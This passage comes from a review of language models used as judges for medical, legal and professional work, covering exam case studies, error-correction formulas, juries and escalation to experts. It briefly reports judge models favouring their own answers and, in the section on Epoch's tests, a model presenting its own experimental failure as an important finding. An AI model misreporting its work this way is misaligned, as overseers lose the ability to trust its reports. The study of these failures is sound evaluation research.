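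*Artificial Authority*, a review of judge models in health care, argues that these models come close to matching clinicians when they assess observable properties of the text, because the boundary between pass and fail is explicit. They do less well on subtler categories such as harm, where clinicians themselves disagree and the data often contain few seriously harmful examples.

### Frontier judges from 2026

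Newer judges still show these differences. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with rubrics on five clinical tasks. On emergency-room cases, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (88%). On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini agreed with them 68% of the time. The average score GPT-5 gave on these cases was 15 percentage points below the physicians' average, while Gemini's average was the same as theirs. All three judges graded the same answers with the same rubric, so the choice of judge matters even when a rubric is used. Validating Claude on the emergency-room cases alone would not have revealed its low agreement with physicians on the diagnostic ones.

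Without a rubric, frontier judges can also favour their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared pairs of answers to questions that clinicians had asked while treating patients. Frontier models, including GPT-5.5, then judged the same pairs without being told which tool wrote each answer. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but not on the order of the others, and they reported larger differences between the tools. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. On average, its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (a Kendall's tau of −0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). GPT-5.5 also ranked itself first in *LegalScope*.

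A reference answer leaves less room for such preferences but can make judges strict. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models from 2025 graded each candidate's output using only the reference standard, without the patient's history. Their scores agreed well with 300 scores from expert panels but were consistently lower, perhaps because the judges marked down reasonable alternatives to the reference.

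### Safety, appropriateness and omissions

Better instructions can bring a model's marks closer to those of experts on some criteria but not others. Bokov and colleagues had six physicians rate second opinions written by language models on difficult published cases. The researchers then used an automated search to find the instructions that brought GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, closest to the physicians' marks. They optimised the instructions for each criterion separately and tested them on cases the search had not used. The table shows the average error on a scale of 0 to 3.

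| Criterion | Best starting instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Clinical safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final clinical conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Optimising the instructions halved the error on factual grounding, which is whether the opinion keeps to the facts of the case. The judge can check this against the case description. The optimised instructions also helped on management, which covers how specific and well justified the proposed tests and treatments are. They did not reduce the error on safety, which covers urgent risks, contraindications and drug interactions, many of which the case description doesn't spell out. An error of one point is the difference between an answer with a "major deficiency" and one that is mostly adequate.

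The judge did worst on the final conclusion, even though it had the correct diagnosis for that criterion. Its average error of 1.67 points is very poor, because a grader that gave every conclusion 1.5 could never be more than 1.5 points off, although the published errors also include some penalties. The criterion combines agreement with the diagnosis, clarity, use of evidence and appropriate uncertainty in a single mark, so a judge that recognises the right diagnosis still has to decide how much the other three should count. The validation sample was small, so the differences between criteria are uncertain.

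Clinicians can also disagree about whether an answer is appropriate. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two independent clinicians and four judge models decide whether 50 answers responded appropriately when important information was missing. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but this is weak evidence that they were too lenient, because any judge that fell between the two clinicians would also be more lenient than the stricter one. Agreement between the clinicians was only 0.47 (kappa), so a developer who consulted just one of them could reach a different conclusion about the models' safety depending on which one they chose. Thai bar examiners similarly disagreed about answers that omitted the decisive section.

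Results on how well language models detect omissions are mixed because researchers test this in two different ways. In the MedFactEval experiment, researchers gave the judges the facts to look for, and the panel of judges did at least as well as a single physician. In the study of eye conditions, a grader assessing completeness had to work out which facts a patient needed, and the model did worse than the doctors.

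## Disputed grades examined one by one

Measures of agreement count any difference between a judge model's mark and an expert's as the judge's error. But experts also make mistakes, and two graders may notice the same fault and deduct different numbers of marks for it. Finding out why the marks differ requires reading the answer and both graders' comments. Researchers in Poland, Brazil and the United States have published enough detail to do this for a few cases, and the expert's mark is not always the better one.

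### Three judgments in a Polish exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take a multiple-choice test, a two-hour written exam and an interview. In the written exam, they read the facts of a dispute and write the judgment. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish open model. Unlike human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and earlier rulings.

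In the exam case, a public body had rejected a company's bid over an incomplete document. The company should have won its appeal, because Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law required the public body to ask for the missing material. Candidates also had to address procedural points, such as whether the appeal was on time when the deadline fell on a Saturday.

The official exam committee marked the three judgments out of 100. A pass requires at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, marked the same judgments.

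| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: judge | Claude: committee | Claude: judge | Bielik: committee | Bielik: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
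| Style and language (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while the judge passed them all comfortably. The committee scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik 29 points apart. The judge's scores differed by only five points from best to worst, and it ranked Claude first.

The two totals for GPT-4.1 differ by 51 points, 50 of which come from legal provisions and facts. On style and language, the judge was within one point of the committee for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but five points higher for Bielik. The row on logic or wording may compare two different qualities. Karp and colleagues describe it as the flow of the reasoning, but the judge was prompted to assess how precise, clear and enforceable the ruling was.

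### Errors that the judge could have caught

GPT-4o's prompt contained the marking criteria and a list of twelve points that a correct judgment should make, including the relevant articles, the right outcome and the exact costs. GPT-4o therefore needed little knowledge of Polish procurement law to notice several of the errors that the committee named. The prompt did not contain the facts of the case.

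One error was in the size of the panel. GPT-4.1's judgment named several members, but the case called for only one, as the list stated. GPT-4o's comments suggest clearer section headings but don't mention this error. Karp and colleagues write that all three models wrongly chose a three-member panel, although their summary of the committee's remarks on Claude describes the opposite error.

The committee found that the judgment written by Claude had the wrong type of signature, mistakes about deadlines and a wrong allocation of costs. The list covered all of these, but GPT-4o reported none of the errors. It also described the legal provisions as "correctly referenced", whereas the committee found that Claude had misapplied several and cited some that don't exist. An Article 514(4) was among the provisions invented in the models' judgments.

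GPT-4o identified the central mistake in Bielik's judgment. Bielik relied on Article 107(3), which prohibits adding documents in some situations, when it should have considered Article 107(2). GPT-4o called this "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two of the 30 points for legal provisions. The committee concluded that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue. It also found the judgment too short to understand, while GPT-4o described parts of it as verbose.

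GPT-4o may have been able to check answers better than it did. In a separate test on 101 cases, Karp and colleagues asked it narrow questions about the facts and gave it the relevant rules. It identified the date from which the deadline ran in 95% of cases and the correct fee in 94%. When grading, it had to read a whole judgment, compare it with twelve points and give marks on eight criteria, all in one reply. None of the twelve points carried its own marks, unlike the elements in the rubrics that improved grading of German exams. GPT-4o might have caught the errors in the panel and the costs if it had assessed each point separately, but Karp and colleagues did not try this.

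### How far the Polish result reaches

Three scripts and one older judge can't show how often judges make such mistakes. The committee knew that models had written the judgments. Its members said this had not influenced them, but Karp and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. There is also no second committee's marking to show how closely experts would agree.

The committee's zeros for legal provisions look severe. The committee itself acknowledged that GPT-4.1 had cited provisions given in the case and that Claude had reached a largely correct result. A more generous committee might have awarded some points. But even with 12 of the 30 points, GPT-4.1 would have reached only 49, and the fundamental errors would have disqualified all three judgments anyway. If the committee was too severe, that affects the size of the gap more than whether the judge should have passed them.

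Errors may also be harder for a judge to detect in answers written by a model. Nagl and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini's marks for German case solutions with those of human reviewers. The two sets of marks for whether the result was correct correlated at 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by models.

### Three passing scripts from the Brazilian bar exam

Model judges came much closer to the official marks on scripts written by Brazilian bar candidates. In the second part of the exam, candidates draft a legal document worth 5 points and answer four questions worth 1.25 points each. The pass mark is 6 out of 10. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) based the OAB-Bench benchmark on this exam. To check their judge, they transcribed three handwritten scripts that successful candidates had shared on a preparatory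 course's website. Each judge received the official answer with comments and a table assigning marks to each element.

| Script | Official mark | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.35 | 9.40 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | 7.75 | 7.45 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | 7.35 | 7.79 |

The judges are models from 2024 and early 2025. Pires and colleagues chose o1 for the benchmark and describe its correlation with human marks as strong. They report no coefficient, however, and three scripts would be too few for a meaningful one. On average, o1's total differed from the official mark by about half a point.

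The perfect match between o1 and the examiner in labour law is partly a coincidence, because their differences on individual parts cancel out. o1 gave 0.4 points more than the examiner for the drafted document, 0.1 more for each of two questions and 0.6 less for another. On that last question, all three judges gave about half the examiner's mark. The examiner may have been generous, or the judges may have made the same mistake.

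Pires and colleagues compared the marks for the criminal and labour law documents element by element and found that the examiner and o1 disagreed on only two of 31 elements. In criminal law, the examiner gave the candidate 0.2 points for requesting a preliminary or conciliation hearing, while all three model judges gave nothing. In labour law, the examiner gave nothing for the candidate's treatment of an alleged forced resignation, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave 0.4 out of 0.5. GPT-4o agreed with the examiner. Pires and colleagues considered the models' readings reasonable under the marking scheme, but they didn't ask the exam board and don't quote the disputed passages.

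Agreement on 29 of 31 elements is weak evidence that the judges can grade, because a judge that gave full marks for everything would also have agreed on 29. The scripts were good, so the examiner withheld marks for only two elements. One of those two is more informative, because all three judges, like the examiner, gave no marks for the candidate's response to a claim about an occupational illness.

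The civil law script would have been the most useful to examine, since it had barely passed, but Pires and colleagues don't break down the disagreement over it by element. All three judges scored it at least 1.35 points above the official grade. Most of the excess was in the drafted document for o1 and GPT-4o, and in one of the questions for DeepSeek-R1. If o1 were equally lenient with a script officially worth 4.6, it would turn a fail into a pass. The study had no failing scripts, which Pires and colleagues name as a limitation.

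### Wrong sums and successful appeals

Some of GPT-4o's errors in grading the Brazilian exam were failures to add marks correctly or follow the prompt, rather than errors about law. Its marks for the elements of the criminal law document add up to 4.8, but it reported 4.6. For the labour law document, it reported 3.5 instead of 3.7. It also gave 2 points for a question worth at most 1.25, because it marked both halves when the prompt asked for only the second. This raised the criminal law script's total above the maximum of 10.

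Human examiners also make mistakes, and Pires and colleagues mention misread handwriting, fatigue and confusion between scripts as possible causes. They cite a private preparatory course that sells appeals to candidates and reports that 41% of the appeals it filed after one recent exam succeeded. Official marks are therefore not always final, but the figure greatly overstates how often examiners err, since candidates with a weak case are less likely to pay for an appeal. If 5% of candidates appealed and 41% of them succeeded, appeals would change only about 2% of all marks.

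Examiners can disagree without anyone having made a careless mistake. Nagl and colleagues found that the highest and lowest marks that blind reviewers gave the same German solution were 23.9 raw points apart on average. Their judge's average mark differed from the reviewers' average by only 0.01 points. Reviewers this far apart can't all be right about a given solution, but the spread does not show which of them is wrong, or whether the judge is.

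### When a third reader decides

Another way to settle a dispute is to ask someone else to assess both grades. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) did this for headings in briefs to the US Supreme Court, the documents in which lawyers set out their arguments. Each heading states its section's argument in a sentence. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from 2025, assessed whether a heading summarised a section well or filled a gap in a table of contents, rating it from 1 to 5 and explaining the rating.

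The researchers also hired assessors online who worked in legal roles and had passed a short test. In a first round with 42 headings, the assessors' average rating was 3.37 and the judge's was 3.48. But in the later comparison, the assessors often disagreed with one another, and some of their reasons were of little use, such as one assessor's objection that a text was short and boring. The researchers suspected that some assessors had used AI themselves.

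One of the researchers with relevant expertise then rated how fair each grade and its explanation were, again from 1 to 5. For section headings, the judge's average rating was 4.6, and the three assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For headings that filled a gap, the judge's average was 4.9, and the assessors' averages ranged from 3.1 to 4.3.

This favours the judge, but the reviewer co-wrote the paper that introduced it, and there were only ten examples for each task. The researchers shuffled the grades and paraphrased the explanations to hide who had written them, but paraphrasing doesn't hide whether an explanation is specific or generic. A good explanation can also accompany a bad mark, as happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Thai bar exam. The assessors were a weaker standard than an exam committee. The result supports o3-mini over these assessors, on a task that depends as much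 on persuasive writing as on knowing the law.

The judge also marked inconsistently. It gave a 5 and a 4 to two identically worded headings arguing that an electoral plan violated the Equal Protection Clause. After reading more examples, the reviewer could seldom tell a 4 from a 5, but found headings rated 3 or lower clearly worse. The judge could therefore separate good headings from poor ones, but a difference of one point meant little.

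*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which automated judges and human graders had disagreed about whether the proof passed, without showing it the earlier marks. Its verdict matched the judges' on 18 proofs and the human graders' on 22. Because GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, this can't establish who was right, but it suggests that the judges were not obviously wrong in many of the disputes.

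The marking scale caused some of the disputed grades. Human graders could give a proof 4 or 5 points, while the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that judges passed and human graders failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. A judge that rated such a proof mostly right but incomplete had to give it either 1, which was far too low, or 6, which was a pass.

### Which errors have a remedy

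These cases contain several kinds of error, and no single remedy fixes them all. The table's judgements are based on the cases, because none of the studies compared the three remedies on the same disputed marks.

| Error by the judge | Correct reference answer | Looking up sources | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false citation | Helps a little | Should cure most cases | Helps with well-known law |
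| Misses an omission or a contradiction | Should help if checked point by point | Helps only if the judge knows what to look for | Should help |
| Treats a decisive fault as minor | Helps only if it sets the marks | Helps a little | No clear benefit |
| Rewards fluent form | Helps | Helps with factual claims | Uncertain |
| Adds up marks wrongly | No effect | No effect | Should help, but a program is safer |

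The Polish answer list gave the right articles, but a good judgment may cite others, and the list couldn't show whether those existed. A simple program could search the statute and find that Article 514(4) does not exist. A real provision applied to the wrong facts is harder to detect, because the grader has to read the provision and compare it with the case file, which GPT-4o did not have.

The Polish exam shows that giving a model a reference is not always enough for it to catch omissions. Stronger models probably use references better. In the Thai bar exam, three leading 2026 models used as judges mentioned the missing section in every explanation they gave for the disputed answers. Without a reference or a checklist, a model has to identify the missing point unaided, which is also why models can miss dangers that clinicians notice in health advice.

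A grader that notices a fault must still decide how many marks to deduct for it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested newer versions of two of their leading judges on the same disputed answers. The strict examiner had given these answers an average of 1.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 6.0 and its successor 6.8, while GPT-5.4 Pro gave 6.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 7.3. The newer models' higher grades aren't proof of error, because they were closer to those of the two lenient examiners. But a better model won't reliably adopt a strict standard that nobody has written down. If an answer should lose most of its marks for relying on the wrong paragraph of Article 107, the marking scheme has to specify this.

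Fluent writing is a plausible explanation for the Polish marks, because the committee itself at first found the judgments convincing. However, GPT-4o may have been generous to everything, since it gave even Bielik's barely intelligible text 85 points. *GPBam*, the benchmark of German public law exams, includes a check that can distinguish good grading from either problem. Its judges also mark the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts, both of which look like legal writing but deserve almost no marks. High marks for these texts would point to the influence of form, or to general leniency if the judge also gave high marks to obvious nonsense.

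Arithmetic errors are the easiest problem to solve. The judge can mark each element, and a program can add the marks and reject any that exceed the maximum. Pires and colleagues found no addition errors by o1, but they recommend such checks because they had not reviewed all of its work.

None of this prevents mistakes by human examiners, who in Brazil already had the official answer and marking table. Examiners can use a model judge's disagreement to decide which marks to check again, but it is a poor reason to change a mark automatically. If GPT-5.5 was right about the 40 disputed proofs, replacing every human verdict with the judges' would have corrected 18 mistakes and introduced 22.

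## What judging errors do to scores, rankings and review work

Most people who use a judge model see only a summary of its grades, such as "70% of the answers are correct", and use it to choose a product or approve a new version. If they know how often the judge marks wrong answers as correct and correct answers as wrong, they can calculate how far the summary is off.

### Correcting a pass rate

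Let t be the judge's true pass rate, the share of correct answers that it passes, and f its false pass rate. The passes it reports come from both groups:

reported share = (true share correct) × t + (1 − true share correct) × f

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share correct = (reported share − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers (t = 0.95) and 45% of wrong ones (f = 0.45), and it passes 700 of a candidate's 1,000 legal answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.70 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45), or 50%. The judge therefore passed 475 of the 500 correct answers and 225 of the 500 wrong ones. The correction fixes the overall score, but it doesn't identify the wrong answers that make up nearly a third of those passed.

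Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and shows that the same judge can score weak candidates too high and strong ones too low. With the rates above, the reported share is too high for any candidate that is right less than 90% of the time and too low for any that is right more often. The judge also shrinks the differences between candidates, so two that are right 50% and 60% of the time get scores of 70% and 75%.

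Experts have to grade some answers to measure t and f, and the formula magnifies any error in those measurements because it divides by t − f. If experts grade 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the judge grades a huge number of answers. Four times as many expert grades would halve the margin. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the false pass rate, so Lee and colleagues propose that experts grade a small pilot sample first and then more of the wrong answers than the correct ones.

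Another approach takes the share of answers the judge marked correct and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's grades exceed the experts' on the answers both have graded. In one test in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), refined versions of this approach gave margins 3 to 15 times narrower than the formula's. But the formula works better when the share of correct answers in the expert-graded sample differs from the share in the rest. In simulations of such differences, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points.

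### Error rates borrowed from other answers

That robustness depends on t and f staying the same. If the experts measured a false pass rate of 0.20 on easier questions, but the rate is 0.45 on the questions being scored, the formula corrects the reported 70% to 67% instead of 50%.

Correcting a judge's score with error rates measured on a different model can make the score less accurate. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a small model but 83% of those from a stronger one. Suppose half of the stronger model's answers are correct and the judge passes 95% of those. The measured accuracy is then 89%, and correcting it with the small model's false pass rate raises it to 90%. The correction moves the estimate slightly further from the true 50% while making it look as if someone has checked it.

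Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, works out how a change in the judge's error rates affects a comparison between an old version of a product and a new one. Suppose both versions are right half the time and the judge passes 95% of right answers from each. It also passes 45% of the old version's wrong answers and 50% of the new version's, perhaps because the new one writes more convincingly. The judge then reports scores of 70% and 72.5%. Correcting both scores with the old version's rates gives 50% and 55%, which doubles the false improvement from 2.5 to 5 percentage points. In general, the correction divides the error caused by the change in rates by t − f, where t is the share of the old version's right answers that the judge passes and f is the share of its wrong answers that the judge passes.

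Li tested this on AI coding agents, where software tests show whether a solution works. Three judges graded 20 pairs of successive agent versions on 250 programming tasks. Correcting the scores with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase may be sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. The judges also accepted more of the failed solutions from more capable agents. In 8 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an upgrade that the software tests could not establish. In a separate test on customer service, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the outcome.

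These are not legal tasks, but a law firm that measures its judge's errors once and then upgrades its drafting model would make the same assumption. It is safer for experts to grade both versions' current answers to the same questions. A judge adds little to such a check. Li found that with 80 expert-graded tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, about as much as grading nine more tasks would. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that when two models are nearly equal, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

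### Rates known only within bounds

Rates estimated from only a few expert grades can be far off, and so can the score corrected with them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this error by allowing each rate to vary only within a range.

Suppose experts have graded 40 of the candidate's answers, 20 correct and 20 wrong, and the judge passed 19 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. From these counts, the method calculates a range that contains each rate with 75% probability. The range is about 0.84 to 0.97 for the true pass rate and 0.33 to 0.58 for the false pass rate. If the judge passes 70% of the remaining answers, these ranges alone would allow a true share from 31% to 73%. The method then looks for the combination of true share, true pass rate and false pass rate that makes the experts' and the judge's grades, taken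 together, most probable. In this example the resulting true share is 50%, the same as the simple formula gives.

The ranges matter when the two sets of grades are hard to reconcile. If the judge passed 85% of the remaining answers, a higher share than expected, more of them could be correct or the judge could be more lenient than it seemed. The method can combine both explanations, but its estimate of the false pass rate cannot exceed 0.58.

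Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe model answers, with Llama models as judges. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best similar methods, or about 5% in terms of the typical error. A version that estimates the rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when expert grades were scarce.

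Wrong bounds introduce an error that more data does not remove. The estimate is most sensitive to a mistake about how often the judge fails correct answers when most answers are correct, and about how often it passes wrong answers when most are wrong. The expert-graded answers must also come from the candidate under test, so the method does not make it safe to borrow rates from another candidate, a problem Shen and colleagues leave to future work.

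### Changing the judge or adding more judges

Replacing the judge can also change a score. If a judge with a true pass rate of 0.90 and a false pass rate of 0.15 replaces the one above, the score for the same 1,000 answers falls from 70% to 52.5%. Anyone comparing this year's score with last year's would think the candidate had got much worse.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined the effect of replacing a judge model with a larger or newer one, using four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The judges graded four sets of general answers, none of them legal, with 200 to 1,997 usable examples each. Of 18 upgrades from one model to the next, only two brought a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. That step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set of 419 difficult pairs.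 On another set, the largest Qwen3 was no better than the smallest (77% against 78%). No MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 percentage points on any set of pairs. The latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on the difficult pairs when the two answers swapped places.

A common response to judging errors is to use a jury, in which several judges vote and the majority wins. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.7, it would be right only 81% of the time under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use.

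Real juries were closer to the second figure. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times, its errors on the difficult pairs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A jury can still reduce leniency if the strictest mark is the one used, as in the German exam study.

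Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. The smallest Qwen3 paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1 was right 32 percentage points more often after the debate than in the first round. But the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A, so some of that gain may not have come from the debate. The best reported pair, GLM-5.1 with the second-smallest Qwen3, was right 89.7% of the time, so a developer could have skipped the debate and used GLM-5.1 alone, which was right 90.0% of the time.

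### Choosing which answers the experts grade

Every remedy so far needs expert grades, so it is worth choosing carefully which answers experts grade. The usual method is random sampling, but a small sample may by chance contain unusually easy or unusually disputed answers.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to avoid unrepresentative samples. Suppose a judge has graded 1,000 answers and the experts have time to grade 50. Several other models also grade all 1,000, which is cheap, and the researcher calculates how closely the judge agrees with them. A program then draws 20 random samples of 50 and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across all 1,000. The experts grade that sample, and their agreement with the judge is the estimate for the whole set.

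Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, Metric Match's estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the true value than those from random samples. It needed 32.5% fewer expert grades to reach the same accuracy, which would save up to $1,041.67 for one medical dataset. Metric Match had a smaller error than random sampling in 84% of comparisons, but it was better at deciding whether a judge's agreement was above a required minimum in 65%.

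The method assumes that a sample typical of agreement among models is also typical of agreement between the judge and the experts. Mistakes shared by all the models could make this assumption false. If every model accepts section 21 notices served after the abolition, the models agree on those answers just as they do on easy ones, so their grades can't show whether the sample contains too few of those answers. The method also aims for a representative sample, so it doesn't help find rare, dangerous errors.

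### Judges of professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, some from law firms such as White & Case, wrote the tasks. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and may require a spreadsheet, slides or a video as well as text. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

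OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. Guessing between the two pieces of work would give about 50%, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the difference between guessing and the experts' own agreement. The average also includes weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's and seldom wins, so a grader that always preferred the professional would do well on those.

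Agreement was lower for the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not grade reliably, for example because it had no internet access or could run only one programming language. They offer the grader as a cheap approximation but still recommend comparison by experts.

The research organisation Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each had one attempt per task, with about as much background as a new employee would get. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*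 that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard on any task.

In the October round of *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their replies too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A model may be a poor reviewer of its own work because a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would have praised the finding. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average in that round, but Hong and colleagues count every one of those tasks as failed, because they would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. An average mark is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can use the work as it stands.

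### Passing doubtful cases to a lawyer

Lawyers can't read every answer and model judges make mistakes, so one compromise is to let the judges settle the clear cases and send the rest to lawyers. LeMAJ proposes something similar for answers about contracts. A simple rule is to use two judges, accept their verdict when they agree on a pass or fail, and send the answer to a lawyer when they disagree. A stricter version also sends a lawyer any answer on which either judge reports low confidence.

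Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and each judge passes 20% of the wrong answers and fails 5% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens under the simple rule as the judges' errors become more alike.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Answers sent to a lawyer | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 46 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 35 |

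Sending an answer to the lawyer only when the two judges disagree works well if their errors are independent. The lawyer reads about a sixth of the answers, and only 12 wrong ones get through. At a correlation of 0.7, nearly four times as many wrong answers get through, but the lawyer's workload falls by more than two-thirds, so a manager who watched only the workload would conclude that the system had improved. When both judges make the same mistake, they agree, and the lawyer never sees the answer. For example, if both treat section 21 as still in force, they will pass the landlord answer every time, probably with high confidence.

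Some cases should therefore go to a lawyer whatever verdict the model judges give. A program can pick out every answer that relies on a recently amended statute, or every case in which a client could lose their home, but only if someone has listed that change or danger.

For the others, the lawyer can read a random sample of the answers that both judges passed. At a correlation of 0.7, about 6.5% of those answers are wrong, so a sample of 50 has a 97% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The share of wrong answers in the sample also estimates the share among all the passed answers, without borrowed error rates. But to have a 95% chance of finding a serious mistake that occurs in only one passed answer in 100, the lawyer would have to read about 300.
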